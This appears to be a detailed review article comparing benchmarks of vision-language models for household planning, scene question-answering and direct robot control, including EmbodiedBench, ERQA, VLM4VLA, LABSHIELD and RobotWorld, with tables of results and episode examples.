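All these models date from early 2025 or before. Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, for example to test *Capek 0.5* (2026), a model built for robots, but they often compared their systems with old models. *BrainMem* (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newest general-purpose model in the *RoboAgent* comparison (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 67.7% on EB-ALFRED and 58.7% on EB-Habitat.

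RoboAgent has only 3 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained it on thousands of tasks from the collection that EB-ALFRED draws on, though not on the test tasks. It scored 67.0% on EB-ALFRED, matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 22.3% on EB-Habitat, which uses a different simulator. A high EB-ALFRED score can therefore come largely from practice with one simulator's objects and skills.

Models have become much better at navigation. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had fourteen frontier models steer through simulated buildings using one ordinary camera and basic movements. On samples of 100 episodes from six benchmarks, the best models came close to the human tester or did better. On one test of following route instructions, success reached 88% when the model could also use mapping software. These tasks differ from EmbodiedBench's, but GPT-4o's 57.7%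 is clearly out of date as a guide to what models can do.

### The same tasks without images

Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on text alone.

| Environment | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, text only | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
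| EB-Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o solved 174 of the 300 tasks without images and 169 with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Images did not help even on tasks whose instructions identify objects by colour or shape, where it solved 52% without them and 46% with them.

Models did much worse at navigation without images. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 55% to zero when the target was out of view at the start. Yang and colleagues report a loss of 40% to 70% on low-level tasks, which matches GPT-4o's relative losses of 44% in manipulation and 70% in navigation. GPT-4o-mini lost three-quarters of its navigation score. Its manipulation score rose, but the scores with and without images are both too low for the change to mean much.

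The long tasks in EB-Habitat are the one exception to the household averages. On these, GPT-4o fell from 64% with images to 36% without. The robot can travel only to furniture, so it has to notice what is on each piece when it arrives, many times over a long task. This is probably why images mattered there and not in EB-ALFRED, where the "find" skill does the searching.

### How text can stand in for sight

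A model can complete an EB-ALFRED task blind because the text already contains most of what the camera would show.

| Text in the prompt | What the model no longer has to see |
|---|---|
| The instruction | Which objects matter and where they should end up |
| The list of permitted skills | Which objects are in the house |
| The "find" skill | Where each object is, since the simulator takes the robot there |
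| Failure messages | Whether the gripper is full or a cupboard is shut |
| The record of earlier actions | What the robot is holding and how far it has got |

The prompt also contains each skill's preconditions in English. For example, the robot can pick up an object only if it is close to the object, its gripper is empty and the object is not in a closed container. If the lettuce starts inside the closed fridge, a blind model tries to pick it up, receives the reason for the failure, opens the fridge and tries again. The model can get the remaining information from general knowledge, such as that most people wash lettuce in a sink.

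Yang and colleagues measured how much this text matters on the 50 most basic EB-ALFRED tasks. Removing the simulator's messages lowered GPT-4o's success by 10 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. Removing the worked examples lowered their success from 64% and 72% to about 40%. They also read 60 of GPT-4o's failed episodes from EB-ALFRED and attributed 55% of the errors to planning, 41% to reasoning and 4% to perception. The low share for perception does not show that GPT-4o perceived the scenes well, because it seldom needed the images.

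ALFWorld, another test with chores from the same collection, gives the model less information in its text. One version provides images, and the other provides written descriptions of the objects in view and the result of the last action. The robot can travel only to furniture, so the model has to search. According to figures that Xu and colleagues collected from earlier studies for their RoboAgent paper, GPT-4o could plan most of these chores when given descriptions, solving 78.6% in familiar rooms and 83.6% in unfamiliar ones, but it solved only 24.0% from images. The gap is very large, though the prompts may also have differed because the figures come from different studies.

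Other tests put the same kind of help into the prompt. For its household tasks, *AgentSpec* (2026) supplies a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres along with the image. In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell their agents in words what each object looks like and where it might be, because they want to study teamwork separately from search.

### A benchmark that requires looking

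*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) has 108 tasks in which the right actions depend on what is visible. One instruction is to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may be clean or dirty, and empty or full. If it is dirty, a model that planned to put it straight into the coffee machine has to detect the dirt and go to the sink instead. If the sink is full of other things, the model has to clear them out first.

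The simulator handles walking and finding objects. The model writes a complete plan at every turn, but the simulator carries out only the first action. The model then receives pictures from before and after that action. The only text feedback is "Success" or "Failure", with no reason.

Tupini and colleagues then removed the images. In another test without images, they restored the detailed failure messages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

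| Model | Images | No images | No images, failures explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 36.1 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 35.2 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3 | 25.0 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 16.9 |

The three strongest models solved more than 70% of the tasks with images, at least twice as many as without, which shows that they use images to change their plans. GPT-4o solved 23.4%, which shows how much models have improved since the EmbodiedBench tests. Qwen3-VL-235B did better with detailed failure messages and no images than with images and feedback that reported only success or failure.

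Claude Opus 4.5 still solved over a third of the tasks without images. The prompt lists the objects in the room and the rules of the simulated world, and in some tasks nothing unexpected turns up. A model without images could also wash every dish in case it is dirty, although the step limit discourages this. For all but the shortest tasks, the limit is at most twice the length of a known solution. Even a carefully designed benchmark therefore needs to test each model without images as well as with them. The difference between the two scores is better evidence that a model uses the images than the score with images is. Detailed failure messages should be off in both runs, because they can help a model fix a plan it made without using the images.

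Some models still had trouble reading the pictures. The simulator shows a held object floating at the bottom of the picture, where it can seem to lie on a table, so Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand over it. Without the hand, GLM-4.6V's score fell from 30.6% to 15.7% and Kimi-K2.5's from 68.8% to 61.4%. They also report that models did worse without the picture from before the action, but Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 72.5% to 78.7% and Claude Opus 4.5's by about one point. Scores varied between runs even at settings meant to remove randomness, so small differences mean little.

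### Scoring the parts of planning separately

Embodied Agent Interface, a 2024 benchmark by Manling Li and colleagues, scores four parts of planning separately on chores from two household simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. It uses only text, so it cannot test how well models understand images.

In goal interpretation, the model turns an instruction into predicates, such as "the lettuce is clean" and "the lettuce is in the fridge". In subgoal decomposition, it lists the intermediate states to reach, and in action sequencing it writes the actions. In the fourth test, transition modelling, it gives the preconditions and effects of each action in a notation like PDDL.

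The benchmark also sorts errors by type. A model may name an object or action that does not exist (a hallucination) or try an action that an object does not allow, such as opening a table (an affordance error). Planning errors include missing steps, unnecessary steps and steps in the wrong order.

*Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) ran the four tests on VirtualHome with two small models, each tested alone and then with a method that draws on several answers from the same model.

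| Test and measure | OpenPangu-7B, alone | With the method | Qwen2.5-7B, alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation, precision | 30.1 | 53.9 | 49.2 | 17.9 |
| Subgoal decomposition, task success | 40.6 | 73.3 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Action sequencing, task success | 14.4 | 32.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Transition modelling, precision | 12.3 | 56.4 | 25.8 | 57.6 |

Both models were much better at naming the intermediate states than at writing every action. The method helped in almost every case, but it cut Qwen2.5-7B's precision on goals by nearly two-thirds, which could be missed in an overall average.

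Larger systems score higher and have different weak points. On BEHAVIOR, the system in *ReCAPA* (2026) reached an F1 score of 84.8 on goals, ahead of baselines that included o1-preview and Claude 4. Its action sequences ran without an illegal step 84% of the time and reached the goal 77% of the time, so illegal steps were a more common fault than legal plans that missed the goal. Only 53% of its subgoal lists succeeded. Subgoals were easier than actions for the small models on VirtualHome but harder for ReCAPA on BEHAVIOR, which means that results from one simulator are a poor guide to which tasks are hard for a model in general.

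Goal interpretation is the first step, and Lei and Liang (2026) point out in *Generate-then-Rank* that an error there carries through to every later step. If the model omits "the lettuce is clean" from the goal, a symbolic planner will return a valid plan for putting dirty lettuce in the fridge.

### Chores that take hundreds of steps

Most of these episodes take no more than a few dozen actions. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) introduced LongAct, which has 300 much longer episodes in simulated houses with several rooms. A typical instruction is to set up a study by placing a laptop and a mug of pens on the desk, bringing a cup of coffee and turning on the lamp. An episode has nine goals on average and usually takes people more than 500 steps.

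GPT-5 proposed the objects for each episode, human annotators designed the task, and a second team checked it. A checklist lists the correct final state of every relevant object. One score is the share of checklist items that are correct, and the other is the share of episodes with every item correct.

The agent moves 5 centimetres or turns 30 degrees at a time, and it can pick up, place, open, close and slice things, and switch them on and off. The simulator also supplies exact distances and an outline of each object, so the model needs the images mainly to tell similar objects apart.

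Zhu and colleagues tested VLMs on their own and in HoloMind, their agent that uses a VLM in several roles. One planner splits the chore into goals and works out how they depend on each other, and another splits each goal into small tasks. An executor carries out the tasks, a memory stores a map of the objects seen so far, and a critic looks for mistakes and orders corrections. In the table, one movement step is 0.25 metres of travel or a 30-degree turn.

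| Agent | Checklist items correct (%) | Whole chore correct (%) | Movement steps | Object interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 92.9 | 66.7 | 376 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5 with HoloMind | 59.0 | 16.0 | 1,982 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with HoloMind | 51.2 | 15.0 | 1,692 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5-mini with HoloMind | 38.4 | 9.0 | 2,304 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with HoloMind | 24.5 | 3.0 | 1,896 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1 | 0 | 2,981 | 3.1 |
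| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.7 | 0 | 2,598 | 0.3 |

The human tester got everything right in only 67% of the episodes, so 16% is best compared with that figure rather than with 100%. GPT-5 moved about five times as far as the person but handled objects less than half as often. It seems to have spent most of its effort wandering and searching.

If errors were independent, an agent that got 59% of items right would finish fewer than 1% of nine-item chores. GPT-5 finished 16%, so its correct items must cluster in the easier episodes.

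Zhu and colleagues removed or upgraded one component at a time. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the full system scored 51.2% on checklist items. The score fell to 29.2% without the critic and to 32.6% without the planner that splits up the chore. Removing the record of past actions and lessons left the score at 51.3% but made the agent travel about 500 steps further. With the 8B model, the system scored 24.5%. Using the 32B model only in the lower planner raised this to 42.8%, and no other single upgrade added more than 4 points. The lower planner is the role most closely tied to the contents of the house, since it decides which objects the robot has to locate and where to look for them.

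They also introduced an improvement rate, meant to show whether an agent gets better during a chore. They cut the curve of its score over time into *k* equal pieces, fit a straight line to each, and measure how fast the slopes of those lines rise from piece to piece. If that rise is *aₖ*, the improvement rate is

I = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σₖ *aₖ*, for *k* from 2 to *n*

The bare models scored slightly below zero, while GPT-5 with HoloMind scored 1.70 and the human tester scored 1.78. But a rising rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent is learning. Anyone in an unfamiliar house has to find things before putting them away, so even an agent that learned nothing would tend to earn its points late.

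Zhu and colleagues used a language model to classify 301 failed checklist items. The model attributed 46.3% to execution, where the robot did not reach the right position or handled an object wrongly, 27.7% to planning, and 26.0% to perception and memory. In the perception and memory failures, the agent had most often seen the object but did not retrieve it from memory or retrieved the wrong one. Only 4% of all failures involved an object the agent had never found.

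LongAct was meant to test planning separately from control, but nearly half the failures came from execution, so its scores understate how well the agents planned. Shorter instructions, closer to what people would say, lowered scores substantially. According to Zhu and colleagues, the agents revised their plans only after something had failed and did not first look around for the information they needed.

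In one episode, the critic identified why the robot could not slice a loaf of bread, which was that the loaf was not resting on a surface, and proposed a fix. In another, the robot put a book in the wrong place and the agent did not detect the error. When the agent went to pick up a second book, its record no longer matched the room. The critic could not repair the mismatch, and the episode ended with the chore unfinished.

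## Whether answering questions about a scene predicts acting in it

Household simulators are slow to run and hard to build, so developers often judge a VLM for robots by showing it pictures and asking questions about them. Google DeepMind (2025) averaged 15 such tests to compare its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with GPT-5. Such comparisons are only useful if a model that describes a scene better will also act in it better. Researchers have begun to check that assumption, and so far there is little evidence for it.

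### What the questions ask

The best-known question set is ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering), which Google DeepMind introduced in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its report on the robot models of that name. It has 400 multiple-choice questions, 28% of them with more than one image. The questions cover positions, trajectories, the next action, the state of objects, pointing, the steps of a task, and how several views of one scene fit together.

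*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reprints a typical question from Robo2VLM, a similar set based on 176,000 recorded robot movements. A robot has to flip the switch on an extension cord, and the model must choose the coloured arrow that shows where the robot will move next. The options are yellow, blue, purple, green and "none of the above", and the last is correct. To answer, the model has to find the switch and the gripper and compare directions, but it doesn't have to know how far to move, how hard to press or what to do if the gripper misses.

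Other tests require coordinates. In a pointing test, the model gives a point in the picture, such as a free spot on the table, and is marked correct if the point falls inside the right region. To grasp an object, a robot also needs an angle for its gripper.

Questions about task progress use video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a 2026 model that plans tasks and relies on a separate VLA for movement, assigned 57.4% of video frames to the correct one of five completion bands, according to the technology news site The Gadgeteer. Random guessing would get 20%.

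### Scores on ERQA and a harder successor

In February 2025, the best model in Google's comparison, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, answered 48.3% of ERQA questions correctly, or 54.8% when prompted to reason step by step. A team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence later ran newer models on ERQA and on its own 800-question set, *ERQA+*.

| Model | ERQA (%) | ERQA+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.0 | 57.3 |
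| GPT-5 | 59.3 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 45.8 | 19.3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 36.0 | 15.0 |

Companies have released stronger models since, so 66% is probably below today's best.

No ERQA question has more than four options and many have only two, so guessing gets more than a quarter of them right. Phi-4's 36% may be little better than chance. ERQA+ makes guessing harder by including sorting, matching and counting questions. It excludes every question that GPT-5-mini could answer without the picture, a precaution that most household benchmarks lack. It also excludes questions that several weak models all got right, so part of the wider gap between small and large models comes from how the questions were chosen.

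The team also objects that most ERQA images show general scenes such as streets. This seems inconsistent with Google's account, which lists the sources as its own photographs and five datasets, including robot recordings and first-person videos.

On ERQA+, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 83.0% of the questions about matching several views but only 37.9% of those about relative distance, which a robot needs to judge whenever it reaches for something.

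### Question scores and success at acting

Scores for four models on both ERQA and EmbodiedBench, a benchmark of household, navigation and manipulation tasks, allow a rough check. All scores are percentages, and the models used step-by-step reasoning on ERQA.

| Model | ERQA | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
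| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.3 | 52.3 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.8 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.5 | 24.0 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 4.8 |

The four models ranked in the same order on ERQA as on navigation, the task where GPT-4o depended most on images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third on ERQA but first on both sets of household tasks, which GPT-4o could do almost as well without images. These results hint that answering questions about a scene predicts acting in it better when the task depends on images, but four models are too few to establish this.

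VLM4VLA is a controlled experiment, though it tests VLMs as robot controllers rather than planners. Zhang and colleagues turned nine open-weight VLMs into VLAs in the same way, by adding one token to the end of the model's input and a small network that converts the model's output for that token into arm movements. These additions make up less than 1% of the parameters. The researchers then trained each whole model on the same robot recordings, with a single camera image as input, and tested it in three simulators.

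In Calvin, the robot trains on three versions of a tabletop scene and is tested in a fourth with different colours. Its score is the average number of tasks it completes in a sequence of five. In SimplerEnv, the model learns from recordings of a real arm, then has 24 attempts in simulation at each of four tasks: picking up a carrot, an eggplant or a spoon, and stacking a cube. Libero-Long has ten longer tasks with 50 attempts each.

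| VLM | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
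| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| **Correlation with question score (*r*)** | | **0.84** | **−0.36** | **−0.19** |

Each model's question score is its average on 18 tests of image understanding, including ERQA. This score predicted success well in Calvin but not at all in the other two simulators. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last in Calvin and first in SimplerEnv.

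The Calvin correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes largely from the gap between the six Qwen models and the other three, which had not been run on the full set of tests. Zhang and colleagues estimated those three models' question scores from a few other tests and then lowered the estimates. Among the Qwen models, the smallest did best.

The negative correlations are just as uncertain. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to 0.40 for SimplerEnv and from −0.76 to 0.54 for Libero, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Seven of the nine models scored between 43% and 47% on Libero, which leaves little variation to predict, and chance alone can move a SimplerEnv score by ten points either way. These results give no good reason to choose a VLM of this size for a robot arm by its question-answering scores, but they can't show that answering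 questions and controlling the arm are unrelated abilities.

Starting from a trained VLM improved performance. When Zhang and colleagues started Qwen2.5-VL-3B from random weights instead, it completed 1.38 tasks in Calvin rather than 3.86, and its SimplerEnv score fell from 48% to 16%.

These VLMs also had to learn to move an arm, which changed them. A robot whose VLM only chooses named skills uses the model much as the question tests do, so the four-model comparison is more relevant to that kind of robot.

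### Predicting what an action changes

A planner has to know what the scene will look like after an action, but few tests measure this directly. In their survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks and found five that explicitly assess whether a model anticipates the effects of actions and three that assess whether it can verify an outcome. Embodied Agent Interface tests models on the effects of actions, but only in text.

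*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same ability with pictures. Its 8,972 puzzles, each with three to ten pictures, come from 29 household activities in the BEHAVIOR simulator, seen from the robot's viewpoint. The pictures are frames where something changed, such as the robot's hand closing on a drill.

In the forward puzzles, the model receives the first picture, the changes in order, and the other pictures shuffled, and it must put those pictures in order. In the inverse puzzles, the pictures are in order and the model must put the changes in order. A program accepts any order that fits. The table gives the percentage of individual steps that were right.

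| | Forward, 3 pictures | Forward, 6 | Forward, 10 | Inverse, 3 pictures | Inverse, 6 | Inverse, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.6 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 64.2 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 60.8 | 37.0 | 87.9 | 70.0 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 75.8 | 45.9 | 25.2 | 82.3 | 53.4 | 30.6 |

Some of the decline occurs because guessing works less well on longer puzzles. In an inverse puzzle, a random answer places about half the changes correctly when there are three pictures and a ninth when there are ten. But people did no worse on the long puzzles than on the short ones. The 30 models Wang and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and closed models have since improved a lot on other picture tests, so the gap may now be smaller.

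On 960 puzzles made from videos of real rooms, InternVL3.5-241B got 25.7% of the steps right in forward puzzles with ten pictures, almost the same as in the simulator, so simulated graphics were not the problem. The camera mattered more. GPT-5 mini did significantly worse with wide-angle and fisheye lenses, and on forward puzzles when the camera was half a metre higher. Many robots have cameras like these.

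ENACT tests prediction less than its design suggests, because it describes each action by its result. For example, the model is told that the fridge is now open, rather than that the robot pulled the handle, so it does not have to work out what the action did. A low score therefore shows that the model has trouble following changes through a series of pictures, but is weaker evidence about whether it knows what pulling a handle does.

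When Wang and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors in the inverse puzzles, missed changes and invented changes each made up 41.8%. They take the many invented changes as a sign that models rely more on expectations learned from text than on the pictures. But the two shares are equal because of the puzzle format. The model can only reorder a fixed list, so a change in the wrong place usually counts twice, as missing from one step and invented in another.

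### Naming a hazard and planning around it

An ERQA question directs the model's attention to whatever matters, but a robot at work has to notice it unprompted. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference for laboratory safety. It has 164 tasks set at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, photographed by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Each task has one of four danger levels. The robot may go ahead at the lowest level, must stop and alert someone at the third, and must refuse at the highest.

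Models first answer multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second test they write their own answers, and Sun and colleagues score the hazards the models name separately from the plans they propose. Nobody carries out the plans. The table gives the percentage scores on both tests for people and five of the models.

| | Multiple choice, all questions | Multiple choice, planning only | Match with experts' list of hazards | Average plan score | Plans that passed |
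|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 36.8 | 86.6 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9 | 78.9 | 30.5 | 84.0 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 79.0 | 38.2 | 73.7 | 42.1 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 37.2 | 79.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 76.4 | 24.3 | 78.4 | 32.9 |

People did almost as well when they had to write their answers as they did on multiple choice, so the written test is not much harder in itself. The models did far worse on it, and they were worst at naming the hazards. GPT-5.2's plans scored nearly as high as people's on average, but only half of them passed. On the two most dangerous levels, it judged 67.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with 94.5% for people. A good multiple-choice score is not enough reason to send a model's plan to a robot.

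Across the ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Sun and colleagues' table, scores on the multiple-choice laboratory questions correlate at about 0.57 with overall scores for written answers. The multiple-choice scores therefore help to rank models, though they badly overstate how safe any one model is. Sun and colleagues call general multiple-choice safety scores a poor predictor of safety in the laboratory, which is a little too strong for the laboratory questions.

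### Whether the fault lies in the questions, the training or the controller

Perhaps the questions test the wrong skills. If so, a model could get much better at answering them without controlling a robot any better, and this is what Zhang and colleagues found. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on robot-related question sets before turning it into a VLA. Its score rose by about 20% on a pointing test and by 60% on Robo2VLM's own test questions. The four resulting VLAs averaged 3.76 to 3.85 completed tasks in Calvin, against 3.86 without the extra training. Three variants of the 7B model, including RoboBrain 2, designed as a general "brain" for robots, also did slightly worse than the original. LABSHIELD's multiple-choice options can name a hazard that the model would otherwise have missed, which also supports the idea that the questions test the wrong skills.

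Better questions may make a model's answers a better predictor of how well it acts. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) introduces ERIQ, which adds questions about recovering from errors and about what a nearby person intends to do.

Another possibility is that learning to describe pictures does not teach a model what it needs to know about actions. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the vision component, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numbers for the language part. When they kept it fixed during robot training, the average number of tasks completed in Calvin fell from 4.06 to 2.82 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 3.51 to 0.50 for PaliGemma-1.

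In a further experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B learned to predict the movements in recordings of a real robot arm before being built into vision-language-action models whose vision component stayed fixed. Success in the SimplerEnv simulator rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when this earlier training included the vision component, but only to 28.0% when it was limited to the language part. The recordings show real scenes, so adapting to the unfamiliar look of a simulator can't fully explain the gain. A vision component trained to support descriptions seems to lack details that movement requires.

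This is the most direct evidence for the second explanation, but the VLAs later trained on the same recordings, so the vision component had in effect already trained on the task. When the vision component was trained in both stages, the advantage shrank to about 3 points. ENACT bears on this explanation less directly, because its puzzles include the effects.

The failure could also lie in the controller. All nine VLMs in VLM4VLA used the same kind of small controller, so it can't easily explain why some did better than others, but it could have held them all back and hidden real differences. Seven of the nine never stacked the cube, although a cube on a table is easy to see. π0, a VLA with a more elaborate controller on top of PaliGemma-1, stacked it in 25% of attempts, compared with 4% for PaliGemma-1 with the small controller. In Calvin, however, both averaged 3.51 tasks.

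Whether the controller receives the arm's position may also matter. ThinkAct, a VLA built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, completed 70.9% of the Libero tasks, while the same VLM with the small controller completed 45.0%. ThinkAct was also trained with reinforcement learning, which confounds the comparison, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that it benefited from receiving the arm's position, which their models did not.

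## General-purpose models controlling simulated robots

The VLMs in VLM4VLA learned to move an arm by training on robot recordings. In the autumn of 2026, many researchers skipped that training and gave a general-purpose model software tools for moving a robot, letting it work out from camera images where the gripper should go. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off a wave of such studies within weeks of its release, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). The program between the model and the robot, called a harness, sends the model images and measurements, turns the model's answers into motion, and reports what happened.

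General-purpose models find it much harder to control a simulated robot directly than to choose from named skills. In EmbodiedBench, every model from early 2025 completed less than 30% of the tasks that required direct control of an arm.

### How RobotWorld works

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind EmbodiedBench, built RobotWorld from 84 simulated tasks taken or adapted from 20 existing projects. In 38 of them, fixed arms or robotic hands handle objects, and in another 20 the arms are mounted on a mobile base. The rest involve legged robots (11), wheeled vehicles (11) and drones (4).

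The model receives a goal in words, a description of the robot's tools and the current observations. It then calls a tool with numbers, such as a position for the gripper, angles for the joints or power levels for a drone's four rotors. The simulator carries out a short motion, and the model sees the result before its next call. The same numbers can have different effects on different robots. In one kitchen simulator, holding a command for ten steps moves the arm ten times as far as holding it for one, while in a tabletop simulator it keeps the arm at one fixed target.

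Between movements, the model can usually run code in a separate workspace, for example to locate a coloured block in an image. The simulated physics stops while the model reasons or calculates. The model cannot move the robot from this workspace, and it cannot read the simulator's hidden state.

A program judges success from the simulator's records, regardless of the model's own report. Placing a mug in the middle of the table counts as a success only if the mug rests on the table and the gripper has let go. A drone carrying a hanging load must keep the load close to its target, nearly still and barely swinging for the last two seconds of the episode.

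Each task limits the number of control steps, the short time units in which the robot moves, and the number of tool calls that don't move the robot. An episode usually ends after 15 such calls in a row, or after 30, 60 or 120 in total, depending on the task.

### Results and cost

Yang and colleagues ran five models once on every task in late September and early October 2026. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

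| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects, fixed base | 38 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Handling objects, mobile base | 20 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Legged movement and balance | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flying | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
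| **Total** | **84** | **16** | **13** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **21** |

None of the five models solved any of the other 63 tasks. These include all ten household chores from the BEHAVIOR simulator, such as setting a table, and all nine tasks that require two five-fingered hands. The models did best on short tabletop tasks. GPT-6 Astra stacked four coloured blocks in a given order, and both it and Claude Opus 5.5 put three fruits on a plate.

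The two leading models were good at different things. GPT-6 Astra solved 13 of the 45 tasks that depend on reaching the right position, compared with 6 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 solved 4 of the 20 tasks that require continuous balance or tracking, compared with 1 for Astra. In one, it used a drone to keep a ball in the air for 16 seconds, hitting it 15 times, while Astra lost the ball after three hits. Some of these successes are not evidence that the models can read images, because the models received exact positions and speeds as numbers for the juggling drone, the hanging load and a four-legged robot recovering from a push.

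The table below shows what the runs cost at list prices, including the failures. Kimi K3's cost is estimated from the 57 episodes with valid records.

| Model | Cost of all 84 tasks | Cost per solved task | Median time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $9,913 | $620 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,916 | $224 | 54 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | $624 | $312 | 68 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $34 | $34 | 16 minutes |
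| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $67 | $67 | 13 minutes |

The last two models look cheap partly because they often failed early. Both are also lighter "Flash" versions, so their scores are a poor guide to what their makers' strongest models can do.

### Inside the episodes

GPT-6 Astra was the only model to plug a charger into a power strip. The task uses two arms, and the charger has to sit upright in the socket to a set depth. Partway through, Astra tried to tilt the camera on the idle arm's wrist downward to check the alignment. The motion planner, which works out how the arm can reach a requested position, rejected the command. Astra lowered the idle arm, moved it closer and requested the same tilt, which the planner then accepted. After a few more adjustments, Astra released the charger and moved the arms away, finishing at step 323 of 400. Yang and colleagues caution that the better view may not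 have been what made the insertion succeed. Astra did respond to the refusal by moving the arm, whereas ViPlan's grounders often repeated refused commands.

Kimi K3 knocked over a bottle while reaching for it, about 42 steps into a task that required pouring liquid into a cup. Its next note correctly described the bottle as lying on its side. It then closed the gripper above the bottle, missed, and kept trying with the same arm until step 240. When it switched to the other arm, too little time remained, and the episode ended at step 400 before it had grasped the bottle. Kimi identified the problem correctly but spent half of the episode making small corrections to an approach that no longer suited the situation.

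In a vegetable-chopping task, Kimi K3 never reached the kitchen, so the run didn't test whether it could cut a vegetable. It made 69 movements, all to look around, drive or get clear of furniture, and was still trying to get to the kitchen when it reached the 2,000-step limit. In a task with a keyboard and mouse, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote scripts to model the robot's arms and examined pictures of the hands, but reached its 15-call limit without moving the robot.

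Recovering too late was a problem mainly in tasks that required balance. In one, GPT-6 Astra had to keep an inverted pendulum upright on a drone while following a moving target. Its final error was only 2.5 centimetres, but it failed because it was outside the permitted range when checking began and held the pendulum steady for only the last 0.57 seconds instead of the required one second.

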